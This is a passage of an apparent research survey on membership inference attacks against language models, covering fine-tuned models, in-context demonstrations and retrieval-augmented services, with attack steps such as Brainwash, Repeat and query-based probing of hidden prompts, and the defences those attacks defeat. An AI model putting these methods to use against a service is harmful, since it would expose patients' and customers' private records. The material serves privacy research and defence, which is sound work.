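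Repetition was a less reliable predictor in other model families. T5, which learns to fill in deleted words, completed sequences with 138 to 158 copies more easily than those with 159 to 196, because the first group was mostly blank space. Duplication count partly reflects the kind of text, and frequently copied text tends to be easy to predict anyway.

### From extraction to membership

Later experiments directly tested whether repetition makes members easier to recognize. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, wrote 200 synthetic sequences of 100 tokens, inserted half of them into public-domain books, and fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion weights on the books for one pass. An attack comparing the model's loss with a reference model's had an AUC of 0.59 when each member appeared once and 0.90 when it appeared ten times. The members and non-members were the same kind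 of text, so the improvement came from repetition. But the dataset held only 8.7 million tokens, so the model had little time to forget the sequences.

In pre-training, the effect looks much weaker. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took sentences from the middle of six novels, counted the exact copies of each in the OLMo 2 pre-training data, and tested the plain loss attack on the 1-billion-parameter version. Most non-members were the same sentences with one word changed. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for 10 to 99 and 0.57 for 100 to 999. It reached 0.83 only for twelve famous lines, which had a median of about 1,200 copies, and such lines are also widely quoted and imitated. Even the scores near 0.6 are weak evidence that the attack detects membership, because the model preferred the author's word to the substitute by about the same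 margin whether the sentence had one copy or a hundred.

The two results are compatible. The founding studies established that repetition makes text easier to extract, but they did not show that every additional copy makes a text noticeably easier to identify as a member. The plain loss attack has no reference model to correct for how hard each sentence is to predict, and a pre-training run spreads the copies over trillions of tokens. A 2026 comparison of data types, covered later, also found that duplication count did not explain which types were easier to detect.

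### Near-duplicates

Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication stopped helping for the most repeated text. Among sequences with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, deduplication cut the extractable share from 3.6% to 1.2%. Sequences with 408 or more copies remained much easier to extract, probably because deduplication had missed altered copies.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much an altered copy contributes. They planted a synthetic sequence together with altered versions of it, continued a model's pre-training on the result, and asked how many exact copies would have raised the AUC of a membership attack as much. If ten altered copies had the effect of six exact ones, each would count as 0.6. They obtained these values for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights:

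| Change to a 100-token sequence | Value of each altered copy |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between 20-token chunks | 0.83 |
| 10 tokens replaced by plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced by random ones | 0.54 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| 50 tokens replaced by plausible alternatives | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Shared wording had more effect than shared meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases had more effect than Llama's, but they also kept many more of the original phrases. In SlimPajama, a large dataset whose developers had removed near-identical documents, a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had about 4,000 other versions within 14 edits of it. Deleting repeated 50-token runs would still leave around 2,500 versions within 20 edits.

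Paraphrases may have a larger effect in stronger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared models' gradients on a document and on its translation. In weak models, the two gradients were often no more alike than those of unrelated documents, but they were more aligned in more capable models. By the formula above, when the gradients align, training on one version should lower the loss on the other. Kazdan and colleagues did not test membership attacks, and Shilov and colleagues tested only models with fewer than three billion weights.

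Near-duplicates also cause false positives. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on news articles and attacked it with LiRA, setting the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on articles with no near-duplicates in the training data. When the data contained a syndicated or lightly edited version of an article but not the article itself, the attack called the article a member 99.7% of the time. Removing the closest matches and retraining did not solve the problem, although full paraphrases caused far fewer false positives. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* proposes counting near-copies as members, which would make most of these results correct. They would still mislead a court trying to establish which publisher's version the developer had used.

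### Two effects of model size

Larger models are not necessarily easier to attack with membership inference, even though extraction increases with model size. Suppose a model has loss L on a text it has not trained on, and training on the text lowers the loss by d. Members then have a loss of L − d and non-members L. A larger model has more capacity to memorize, which tends to increase d, but it also predicts unseen text better, which lowers L. Lowering L equally for all texts would not by itself change the AUC, but it leaves less room for training to reduce the loss, which limits d. For example, a token that already has a probability of 0.90 has a loss of 0.105, so training on more copies of the text can lower its loss by at most 0.105.

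How much d matters depends on how widely L varies between texts. If L follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and d is the same for every text, the loss attack has

AUC = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the single-exposure shift of 0.022 that Banaei and colleagues measured and an assumed s of 0.5, the AUC is 0.512. If a larger model raised d by half, the AUC would be 0.519, and if it halved d, 0.506. The spread s may change with size too, and developers usually train larger models on more text, which gives them more opportunity to forget.

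Lee and colleagues reported perplexities for two sizes of GROVER, a model trained on RealNews, that show the effects of both repeated text and model size. On test articles with no near-duplicate in the training data, the loss fell from 2.76 in the smaller model to 2.25 in the larger one, a drop of 0.51. On articles with a near-duplicate, it fell from 2.62 to 2.04. The gap between the two groups therefore widened only from 0.13 to 0.21. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of news that gets republished, and none of these test articles was itself a training document. Controlled tests in 2024 and 2025, with members and non-members drawn from the same source, were needed to measure how size affects membership inference itself.

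## Fine-tuned models become the target, 2021–2024

From 2021, several groups turned from pre-trained models to fine-tuned ones. In *Memorization in NLP Fine-tuning Methods*, Mireshghallah, Uniyal and colleagues (2022) gave two reasons. Fine-tuning datasets were small, specialized and often private, whereas most pre-training data came from large public collections. A growing number of users also fine-tuned models, while only a few companies pre-trained them.

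Fine-tuned models are also easier to attack, and not only because of their small datasets and repeated passes. The base model is often public, so the attacker has a reference model without training one. The simplest score is the drop in loss from the base model to the fine-tuned one:

s(x) = L(x; base) − L(x; fine-tuned).

Suppose fine-tuning lowers the loss on a hospital note from 3.40 to 2.60. Much of this drop, perhaps 0.60, may come from learning how doctors write, which would lower the loss on an unseen note by the same amount. Only the remaining 0.20 is evidence of membership. Comparing the loss with the base model's corrects for how difficult a text is in general, but not for what fine-tuning teaches about the whole domain. Much of the work up to 2024 tried to correct for that as well.

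### Hospital notes

Jagannatha, Rawat and Yu (2021), in *Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, further trained three public models on hospital notes for up to four passes. The models were GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. BERT and DistilBERT are masked models, which learn to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. The main dataset, MIMIC-III, held 695 million tokens of notes on about 46,000 patients.

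The simplest attack flagged a text if its loss was below the average loss on the training data, which an outsider would not normally know. The strongest attack measured the size of the gradient in each layer and fed these numbers to a classifier trained on a fifth of the members and non-members, correctly labeled. Even with this help, the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by at most about 7 percentage points, with the largest gap for GPT-2. The gap generally grew with each training pass and when the attacker averaged the loss over all of a patient's notes. Patients with rarer combinations of diseases also tended to be easier to identify.

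These low figures did not mean that clinical models were safe. Mireshghallah, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks*, attacked ClinicalBERT, a model trained on MIMIC-III. Because a masked model does not directly give a probability for a whole text, they hid a random 15% of the tokens, measured the model's loss on them, and repeated this with other random selections. They did the same with a reference model trained on biomedical papers and compared the results.

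The new attack by Mireshghallah and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 for the plain loss attack. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 79.2% of members, while the loss attack caught 15.6%. The attacker needed some notes from outside the training data to set the threshold, but the reference model did not have to be trained on medical text. With BERT trained on general text as the reference, the AUC was still 0.88. The target's size made little difference, with an AUC of 0.900 for the base version and 0.904 for the large one. When the researchers combined all of a patient's notes, the AUC rose to 0.99.

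They also repeated the test with non-members from a different collection of medical notes. The AUC of the loss attack rose from 0.66 to 0.81, although the target model and the members were the same. Part of the attack's apparent success in the second test must therefore have come from telling the two collections apart. The same kind of distribution shift later invalidated several results on pre-trained models.

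### Which weights are trained

In their 2022 comparison of fine-tuning methods, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia, newspaper text and emails from Enron, a bankrupt energy company. They trained all the weights, only the output layer, only one of the model's 12 blocks, or only adapters, which are small modules inserted into a model whose own weights stay fixed. The attacker compared the fine-tuned model with the public GPT-2 and set the threshold to give a 10% false-positive rate on held-out text from the same dataset. For the Wikipedia comparison, the researchers chose fine-tuned models with similar perplexity on unseen text.

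| Weights trained | Number (millions) | Perplexity on unseen text | Members caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 38.6 | 23.9 | 81.6% |
| All weights | 124.4 | 23.1 | 19.2% |
| One block of 12 | 7.1 | 23.4–24.4 | 20.8–22.6% |
| Larger adapters | 7.1 | 23.6 | 16.8% |
| Smaller adapters | 0.9 | 21.8 | 15.2% |

The number of trained weights does not explain these results. The output layer contains less than a third of the model's weights, yet training it alone exposed four times as many members as training the whole model. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspected that the layer's position matters, because it turns the model's internal state into predictions. Among small added modules, size may have a limited effect. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that memorization increases and then levels off as LoRA rank, which sets the size of the added matrices, rises.

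The 20-pass training runs also showed that a developer cannot rely on overfitting as a warning of leakage. After an initial phase in which the model improved on unseen text, its perplexity on that text and its generalization gap stayed almost constant for several passes, while the attack identified more and more members. A developer who stops training only when performance on unseen text gets worse will stop too late to prevent this leakage.

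### Comparing a text with its neighbours

Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, started from the difficulty of finding text similar enough to private data to train a good reference model. Their neighbourhood attack uses no reference model and instead compares the target's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered copies, called neighbours:

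1. Use BERT to propose a substitute for each word. BERT sees a blurred version of the original word, because hiding it completely could turn "The patient left early" into "The patient left late".
2. Keep the 100 most suitable neighbours, each with one word changed.
3. Compute the target's loss on the original and on every neighbour.
4. Subtract the original's loss from the neighbours' average loss, and call the text a member if the difference is large enough.

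If the original has a loss of 2.70 and its neighbours average 2.95, the score is 0.25. The method assumes that the original and its neighbours would be about equally likely if the model had not trained on the original.

Mattern and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 60,000 news summaries, 150,000 tweets or 100,000 Wikipedia excerpts, and took equal numbers of non-members from the same sources. They compared their attack with attacks that used several reference models. The "similar text" models were trained on other news or tweets, and the "same source" model was trained on new texts from the target's source, equal in number to the target's training texts. The table gives the percentage of members detected at a 1% false-positive rate, with the AUC in brackets.

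| Attack | News | Tweets | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 3.5 (0.64) | 2.1 (0.60) | 1.1 (0.52) |
| Reference: public GPT-2 | 4.2 (0.76) | 5.7 (0.75) | 1.2 (0.54) |
| Reference: similar text, better of two | 4.9 (0.78) | 6.6 (0.81) | not tested |
| Neighbourhood | 8.3 (0.79) | 7.4 (0.77) | 2.3 (0.62) |
| Reference: same source | 18.9 (0.94) | 13.9 (0.89) | 11.7 (0.90) |

At this false-positive rate, the neighbourhood attack worked best for an attacker without text from the same source, but an attacker who had such text did far better with a reference model. Changing two words instead of one halved the share of news members detected, to 4.1%, and using only five neighbours reduced it to 3.0%.

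A writer's own wording often fits a sentence better than a substitute does, whether or not the model was trained on that sentence. This is a likely source of error, and it also affected Nik Khah's test on novels. Some words are much harder to replace than others, and this variation can hide a small effect of training. If the preference for the original wording were constant, the attacker could allow for it by raising the threshold.

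### A reference model made from the target's own text

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, found a way to approximate the same-source reference model without the private data. A fine-tuned model writes text that resembles its training data, so the attacker can collect this text and train on it. Their attack, SPV-MIA, combines this idea with a version of the neighbourhood comparison:

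1. Take short passages from a public dataset in the same domain and have the target continue them.
2. Fine-tune the public base model on the continuations to make a reference model.
3. Replace about 20% of the tokens in the candidate text x to make an altered version x⁺. Make a second version, x⁻, with replacements that lie in roughly the opposite direction in the model's numerical representation of tokens. Repeat this to get N pairs.
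4. For the target and the reference model, compute how far the probability of x exceeds the average probability of the altered versions.
5. Subtract the reference model's result from the target's.

Written so that a higher score points to a member, the quantity in step 4 for a model M is

V(x; M) = p(x; M) − (1/2N) · Σ [p(x⁺; M) + p(x⁻; M)],

and the final score is V(x; target) − V(x; reference). The pairs help to distinguish a peak from a slope. If the probability simply rises in one direction, x⁺ gains about as much as x⁻ loses, and V stays near zero. If x sits on a peak, both altered versions are less probable and V is positive. Fu and colleagues expected memorization to produce such peaks.

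To run SPV-MIA, an attacker needs token probabilities from the target model and a way to fine-tune its base model. Fu and colleagues tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-J, Falcon-7B and LLaMA-7B (1.5 to 7 billion weights), each fine-tuned with LoRA on Wikipedia text or one of two news datasets. SPV-MIA had an average AUC of 0.924. The next best attack, which used a reference model trained on public text from the same domain, averaged about 0.75, and the neighbourhood attack about 0.60. At a 1% false-positive rate, SPV-MIA identified 46.9% of members and the next best attack about 14%.

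Nearly all of this gain came from the self-generated reference data. In tests on GPT-J and LLaMA, the average AUC was 0.92 for the full attack, 0.89 without the altered versions, and 0.65 without the reference model. The attack also needed little information about the private dataset. It worked about as well with 1,000 queries as with 10,000, and prompting the target with unrelated text reduced performance by at most 3.6%.

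The models had hardly overfitted. After training on news summaries, LLaMA had a perplexity of 9.03 on its training texts and 9.13 on unseen ones, a difference in loss of only 0.011. Fu and colleagues concluded that SPV-MIA detects memorization that begins before overfitting, but an AUC of 0.90 on this model is surprisingly high for such a small difference. If training lowered every member's loss by 0.011, the formula for the loss attack in the previous section would give that AUC only if the remaining variation between texts were about 0.006. This check is rough because SPV-MIA compares probabilities rather than losses, but it is a reason to want independent measurements. Later attacks outperformed SPV-MIA.

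### From a text to a person

All of these attacks require the exact text whose membership is in question. A person worried about their emails may not know which ones a company used. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, therefore asked whether an attacker could tell that a person's writing was in the fine-tuning data by using other texts by the same person. Unlike Song and Shmatikov's audit, this attack needs neither the person's actual training texts nor shadow models. It uses only the fine-tuned model, a reference model such as the public base, and m fresh texts:

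T = (1/m) · Σ log [p(xᵢ; fine-tuned) / p(xᵢ; base)].

If a fine-tuned model has learned a person's habits, names or usual topics, it should also predict their other writing better than the base model does.

Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights on the writing of half the people in each dataset, and set aside a tenth of everyone's texts for the attacker. The attack's AUC was 0.88 for Enron emails, 0.66 for news articles (with each website treated as a "user"), and 0.56 for Reddit comments. One email per person was enough for an AUC of 0.73.

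They explained the differences with a bound on the average score. Let α be the share of the fine-tuning data that comes from the person. If the fine-tuned model matched its data perfectly, and the reference model matched everyone else's writing perfectly, then

average T ≤ α · χ²,

where χ² measures how much the person's writing differs from everyone else's. With α = 0.001 and χ² = 5, the average score could be at most 0.005. The Enron model trained on about 68 people, so each supplied about 1.5% of the data on average. On Reddit there were about 2,600 people, with an average share of 0.04%. Emails are also more distinctive, since they contain names and signatures. When Kandpal and colleagues inserted the same 10-token phrase into every comment by certain Reddit users, the AUC for those users rose from 0.56 to 0.65.

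The Enron result is less precise than it appears from its AUC. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 4.4% of members, or three people out of 68. With only about 68 non-members, a single false positive would push the rate above 1%.

A larger model was no easier to attack. The version of GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion weights predicted the news articles of both members and non-members better than the smaller version did, but the gap between the two groups hardly changed, and the AUC was 0.65 instead of 0.66. How much a person contributed mattered much more. For news sites with an inserted phrase, cutting the contribution from 100 articles to five lowered the AUC from 0.77 to almost 0.5. Removing duplicate articles from each site lowered the AUC for ordinary sites from 0.66 to 0.59. Stopping training early offered little protection, because on news the attack reached 95% of its final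 AUC after 5% of the training.

### Defences

In *SoK*, a review with its own experiments, Amit, Goldsteen and Farkash (2024) compared defences for fine-tuned classifiers. They trained RoBERTa, a masked model similar to BERT, to classify film reviews as positive or negative, or tweets as hateful or not. Their attacker was an auditor working for the developer, who could train attacks on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. For each test, they tried many attack classifiers and reported the best.

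| Training method | Reviews: AUC | Reviews: accuracy | Tweets: AUC | Tweets: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no defence | 0.63 | 89.3% | 0.80 | 79.1% |
| Deleting 30% of the weights afterwards | 0.60 | 85.7% | 0.67 | 69.3% |
| Smaller, distilled model | 0.67 | 86.1% | 0.74 | 78.2% |
| Deleting weights during training, with a penalty on confident answers | 0.58 | 84.2% | 0.58 | 74.5% |
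| LoRA | 0.58 | 88.2% | 0.58 | 79.8% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 2), all weights | 0.53 | 87.1% | 0.54 | 72.4% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 2), LoRA | 0.53 | 87.4% | 0.54 | 74.0% |

Differential privacy gave the lowest AUC, while LoRA gave most of that protection with little or no loss of accuracy. The distilled model, which had a third fewer weights, was easier to attack than the original on film reviews. In separate tests, more passes over the data generally made attacks more successful, and larger batches made them less successful. A larger batch averages the gradients of more examples at each update, and Amit and colleagues suggested that this leaves less trace of any single example.

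The protection from LoRA looks weaker at a 1% false-positive rate. On tweets, the attack identified 2.6% of members without a defence and 1.5% with LoRA. On reviews, it identified 1.2% without a defence and 1.4% with LoRA, so LoRA didn't help, though the undefended model already leaked very little.

Protection also depends on the task and the attack. An attacker sees only two label probabilities from a two-way classifier, but can see the probability of every token from a text generator. SPV-MIA reached an AUC of 0.95 against LLaMA fine-tuned on Wikipedia text with LoRA. When Fu and colleagues switched to a method that trains 0.6 million weights instead of LoRA's 34 million, the AUC fell only to 0.91.

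## Examples placed in prompts, 2023–2026

When an operator adapts a model through its prompt instead of fine-tuning it, the members are the demonstrations in the prompt. For example, a hospital that wants to sort patients' messages by urgency could put a few past messages and their correct labels in a hidden prompt, which its server places before every query. The attacker has a particular message, can send queries like any other user, and wants to know whether that message is in the prompt.

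Demonstrations leak, even though they leave no trace in the weights, because the model processes them again each time it answers. A transformer computes the probability of the next token from everything in its context, and when the current text matches an earlier passage, it tends to repeat what followed that passage. Suppose one demonstration labels the message "Chest pain since this morning" as "urgent". If an attacker submits the same message, the model might give "urgent" a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.80 from the other examples alone. If the attacker submits only the first two words, the model may copy the rest.

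### Confidence in the correct label

Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning*, measured the rise in confidence. They prompted GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, to do four classification tasks: news topics (AG News), film-review sentiment (SST-2), question types (TREC), and whether a passage supports a claim (CB). For each task they tried 1,000 prompts with four demonstrations each, and kept the 50 most accurate ones that had no examples in common. The attack score is the probability that the prompted model gives to the correct label:

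s(x) = p(correct label of x | prompt, x).

The attacker has to know the correct label and see its probability, but needs no reference model. The non-members were the other examples in the task's training data.

For comparison, Duan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on enough examples to roughly match the prompts' accuracy. On SST-2, even the whole training set was not enough, so they used weaker prompts. The table gives the share of members that the attack correctly identified at two false-positive rates.

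| Task | Prompt, 0.1% rate | Fine-tuning, 0.1% rate | Prompt, 10% rate | Fine-tuning, 10% rate | Fine-tuning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 22.2% | 0.1% | 66.1% | 10.5% | 512 |
| CB | 27.2% | 5.1% | 63.2% | 32.5% | 16 |
| SST-2 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 40.2% | 16.7% | 5,536 |
| TREC | 1.9% | 0.3% | 22.1% | 25.8% | 32 |

On AG News, the attack identified 22.2% of the demonstrations, or about 44 of the 200 in the 50 prompts. The same score did no better than guessing on the fine-tuned model. The attack was much weaker on TREC, where at a 10% false-positive rate it identified a slightly larger share of the fine-tuning examples than of the demonstrations.

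Results for individual prompts differ widely from these averages. With four members in a prompt, the share identified can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. On AG News, the standard deviation was 21 percentage points, almost as large as the average. CB has only 250 training examples, so a 0.1% false-positive rate there means no false positives.

An attacker with no particular text in mind would also learn little. AG News has 12,000 training examples, so testing all of them against one prompt at a 0.1% false-positive rate would flag about one demonstration and 12 texts that were not in the prompt. But if the attacker already thought there was a 50% chance that a certain text was in the prompt, a positive result would raise that probability to over 99%.

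Comparing the two methods at matched accuracy makes sense for an operator choosing between them, but the methods used very different amounts of data. Each prompt contained four demonstrations, while the AG News fine-tuning set had 512 examples. The fine-tuned model that leaked most had trained on only 16. Duan and colleagues also trained only GPT-2's last layer and a new classification head, and they attacked the fine-tuned model without a reference model. Later studies used stronger attacks to re-examine whether prompts leak more than fine-tuning.

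### Soft prompts

A prompt can also be a series of vectors, called a soft prompt, in the numerical form that the model uses internally for tokens. The developer places these vectors before the query and adjusts them by training, while the model's own weights stay fixed. A soft prompt holds only what training has drawn from many examples, whereas a written demonstration puts the private text itself into the context at every query. The members of a soft prompt are therefore its training examples, as in fine-tuning.

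Wen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Last One Standing*, compared written demonstrations, soft prompts and LoRA at similar accuracy. On DBPedia, a 14-category task, they used GPT-2 XL with four demonstrations, 800 training examples for the soft prompt and 300 for LoRA. At a 1% false-positive rate, the plain loss attack identified 52% of the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. It identified about 1% of the training examples for the soft prompt and for LoRA, no better than guessing. They attributed the gap to the number of examples, and the attack was indeed weaker with eight demonstrations than with four.

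The plain loss attack may underestimate how much soft prompts leak. In *Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Soft Prompt Transfer for LLMs* (2025), LiRA with eight reference models reached an AUC of 0.561 on soft prompts for SST-2, which is still a weak signal. The AUC fell to 0.526 under differential privacy with ε = 8. Results from 2026 for prefix tuning, a related method, belong with the later work on private fine-tuning.

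### Attacks that need only the answer

An operator can block attacks that rely on output probabilities by returning only text, as many commercial services do. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents four attacks that use only the model's written answers.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Sign of membership |
|---|---|---|
| GAP | The text, for the model to classify | The label is correct |
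| Inquiry | The text, with the question whether the model has seen it before | The model answers yes |
| Repeat | The first three words of the text | The continuation is close in meaning to the real one |
| Brainwash | The text, after more and more copies of it with a wrong label | Many copies are needed before the model gives the wrong label |

Brainwash estimates the model's hidden confidence in the correct label by counting how many wrongly labelled copies of an example it takes to change the model's answer. Suppose the logarithm of the odds in favour of the correct label is 3.0 for a member and 1.0 for a non-member, and each wrongly labelled copy lowers it by 0.8. The model then switches to the wrong label after four copies for the member and two for the non-member. Wen and colleagues found that a threshold of three or four suited most models and datasets. The attack still works if the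 service allows only a fixed list of answers, such as "positive" and "negative", a restriction that would defeat Repeat and Inquiry.

The attacks GAP, Inquiry, Repeat and Brainwash were tested on GPT-2 XL, the 7-billion-weight versions of LLaMA and Vicuna, and GPT-3.5, using AG News, TREC and DBPedia. In each of 500 trials, the prompt contained one demonstration, and the attack was tested on that demonstration and one non-member. Results were reported as advantage, 2 × (accuracy − 0.5), which is 0 for guessing and 100% for a perfect attack. Brainwash came close to 100% in five of the six combinations of LLaMA or Vicuna with a dataset. Inquiry reached 75% with LLaMA on AG News, and GAP never exceeded 54.4%. Against GPT-3.5, Inquiry and GAP did little better than guessing, but Repeat and Brainwash had an advantage of over 60% on TREC, which is over 80% accuracy.

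A prompt with a single demonstration is the easiest target. The Repeat and Brainwash attacks both weakened as Wen and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from one to six, and they weakened faster against the first demonstration than against the last. Demonstrations in the middle were sometimes the safest. With six in GPT-3.5's prompt, the attacker's advantage was 27.6% for the first and 21.6% for the third. An operator could place the most sensitive example in the middle, but the gain in privacy is small and the placement could reduce accuracy.

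The attacks did not steadily weaken across four versions of GPT-3.5 released between March 2023 and January 2024. Brainwash and Inquiry became less effective and then partly recovered in the last version, while Repeat worked better on the newer versions than on the first. An attacker can also combine methods. In one test, a small neural network trained on the Repeat and Brainwash scores of 100 texts reached an advantage of 81.2%, compared with 73.0% and 67.8% for the separate attacks.

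Similar attacks work on models from 2025. In *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) attacked recommenders for films, books and beauty products, built on models that included Llama 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. Each demonstration consists of one customer's history and the items recommended to that customer, both of which the attacker knows. One attack submits the history in an ordinary request and counts how many of the ten recommendations match the known ones. About six or more matches suggest that the customer is a member. Another attack replaces part of the history with very different items and checks whether the recommendations stay much the same. Replacing more items made this attack weaker, perhaps because the model then relied more on the new history than on the demonstration.

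Both attacks worked well on all three datasets. He and colleagues tested 100 members and 100 non-members in each setting, so a single false positive amounts to a rate of 1%. Because the datasets are public, they also checked whether the models knew these customers from pre-training. Given all but the last item in a customer's history, the models named the missing item at most 0.22% of the time for films and never for books or beauty products, so the signal came almost entirely from the prompt.

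### Instructions, filters and averaging

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep its examples secret. Wen et al. found that this instruction weakened the Inquiry attack on the TREC dataset but not on the others, and sometimes made the Repeat attack more successful. He et al. found that it nearly stopped direct questions about a customer from working but left their own attacks largely effective, because those look like normal requests. It helped more with larger models, which follow instructions better.

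Wen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rephrase every answer, which weakened Repeat on all datasets but did nothing against Inquiry or Brainwash, because rephrasing can't hide a yes or a label. They also replaced the real demonstrations with artificial ones made under differential privacy. These were close to gibberish, and Repeat did little better than guessing, but Brainwash kept an advantage of 23%. Using all three defences together lowered the combined attack's advantage from 59% to 11%.

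In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) show why filters fail against a determined attacker. They put a random string into one demonstration in half of the trials, then told the model to answer with one label if the string was in the prompt and another if it was not. The answer contains nothing private for a filter to remove. The attack reliably detected the string in GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5, even when GPT-5 screened the answers for leaks, although the same screening did stop requests to recite the prompt. A random string is much easier to recognize than an ordinary patient's message, so this worst-case test does not estimate how many real demonstrations an attacker would find.

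Averaging predictions across prompts weakens the membership signal. Duan and colleagues divided the examples among K prompts and averaged the K probabilities for each label. If a text's own prompt raises the probability of the correct label by d, the average rises by only d/K, so an increase of 0.16 shrinks to 0.01 with 16 prompts. In their experiments, 16 prompts were enough to bring the average AUC below 0.55 on every task. With all 50 prompts, accuracy on AG News was 82.2%, compared with 73.4% for the average single prompt. The operator must run the model K times per query. The ensemble also uses 200 private examples instead of four, which probably explains much of the gain in accuracy. This exposes more people, though each much less.

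Averaging alone comes with no guarantee. To get one, an operator can let each prompt vote for a label, add random noise to the vote counts, and return the winner. Since a demonstration can change only one vote, the noise makes the outcome differentially private. Choi and colleagues tested this guarantee with the planted string. An attack's success implies that the true ε is at least

log(TPR / FPR),

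so an attack that catches 30% of members at a 10% false-positive rate shows that ε is at least log 3, or 1.1. The measured leak rose with the ε that the method promised, but with many prompts it stayed well below it. Even with no noise at all, splitting the examples among prompts gave some protection that the theory does not count.

Choi and colleagues found no good balance between privacy and quality for text generation. Noisy voting recovered most of its accuracy at an ε of about 0.4 but remained less accurate than ordinary prompting however little noise they added. For longer answers, the method averages numerical representations of the text, and quality hardly improved as ε rose.

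### Examples and documents retrieved for each query

Everything so far concerns a prompt that stays the same across queries. If a server drew four demonstrations at random from a pool of 10,000 for each query, a given example would appear in an average of one in 2,500 prompts. But random examples are often irrelevant, so an operator may have the server retrieve the ones most similar to the query. When an attacker submits a text from the pool, the server will then usually include that same text in the prompt as a demonstration.

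Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*, studied a service of this kind. Each example in its pool is a passage, a question about it and the answer. In their simpler attack, the attacker sends the question with only the opening words of the passage. If the full passage is in the pool, the server is likely to retrieve it, and the model can then answer a question that the opening words do not answer. The attacker repeats this with longer and longer openings and computes

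score = Σ f(answerᵢ, a) / i,

where i is the length of the opening in words and f measures how similar the model's answer is to the correct answer a. A correct answer after 10 words counts ten times as much as one after 100.

The second attack has the service generate the next word at several points in the passage. The attacker compares these words with the real ones and uses a separate local model to convert the similarities into an estimated loss. Both attacks tolerate some rewording. When the attacker had only paraphrases of the passages, the second attack reached an AUC of about 0.88 to 0.89 on three datasets against a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. When the attacker had the exact text, older attacks almost always did better than the new ones.

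A service can block the second attack by accepting the passage and the question in separate fields, so that users cannot make the model continue the passage. Kulkarni and colleagues also adapted the averaging defence. In their version, the server splits the retrieved examples across several prompts, collects the most frequent words in the answers, and has the model write a final answer from them. In most cases this reduced the share of members that their simpler attack caught at low false-positive rates, by up to a factor of five. Differential privacy is harder to add here because existing methods pick demonstrations at random, so that any one record rarely affects an answer, whereas retrieval picks the same record every time the attacker asks about it.

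Many services use retrieval-augmented generation, which retrieves whole documents for the prompt instead of worked examples. Here, a member is a document in the service's database. According to *BudgetLeak* (2025), the first attackers asked the service whether the document was there. Later attackers gave it half the document to continue, hid words for it to fill in, or asked yes-or-no questions about the contents. *DCMI* (2025) points out that other documents retrieved with the target can disturb the signal, and corrects for this by comparing the service's answers to the original query and a slightly altered one.

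Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, instead ask five open questions about the document. An answer scores 1 if a separate model judges that the document logically supports any sentence in it, and a reply of "I don't know" scores −1. The final score is the average, so four supported answers and one refusal give 0.6. On a collection of scientific papers, with the 14-billion-weight model Phi-4 writing the answers, the attack had an AUC of 0.991 and caught 90.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. An earlier attack based on yes-or-no questions had an AUC of 0.915, but Nguyen and colleagues limited it to five questions, and it was designed for about 30.

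The attack's questions are hard to distinguish from normal queries. GPT-4, used as a guard, detected only about 6% of them. A detector for queries unusually close to one document caught more, but it also flagged up to 88% of harmless queries. The attack can be wrong if pre-training covered the subject, because the model may then give answers that match the document without having retrieved it.

### Model size

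Duan and colleagues compared GPT-2 XL with the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, using prompts that gave both about the same accuracy. The smaller model was consistently easier to attack. They suggested that a larger model generalizes better from a few examples, so it is nearly as confident on new texts as on the demonstrations.

Kulkarni and colleagues' results on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, partly agree. The table gives the AUC for two sizes of Gemma when the attacker has paraphrased passages. The figures in brackets are the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

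| Attack | Gemma, 2 billion weights | Gemma, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss | 0.880 (12.3%) | 0.876 (25.6%) |
| Opening words only | 0.787 (12.2%) | 0.563 (2.0%) |
| Brainwash | 0.723 (12.3%) | 0.529 (1.2%) |
| Repeat | 0.673 (12.5%) | 0.546 (2.6%) |
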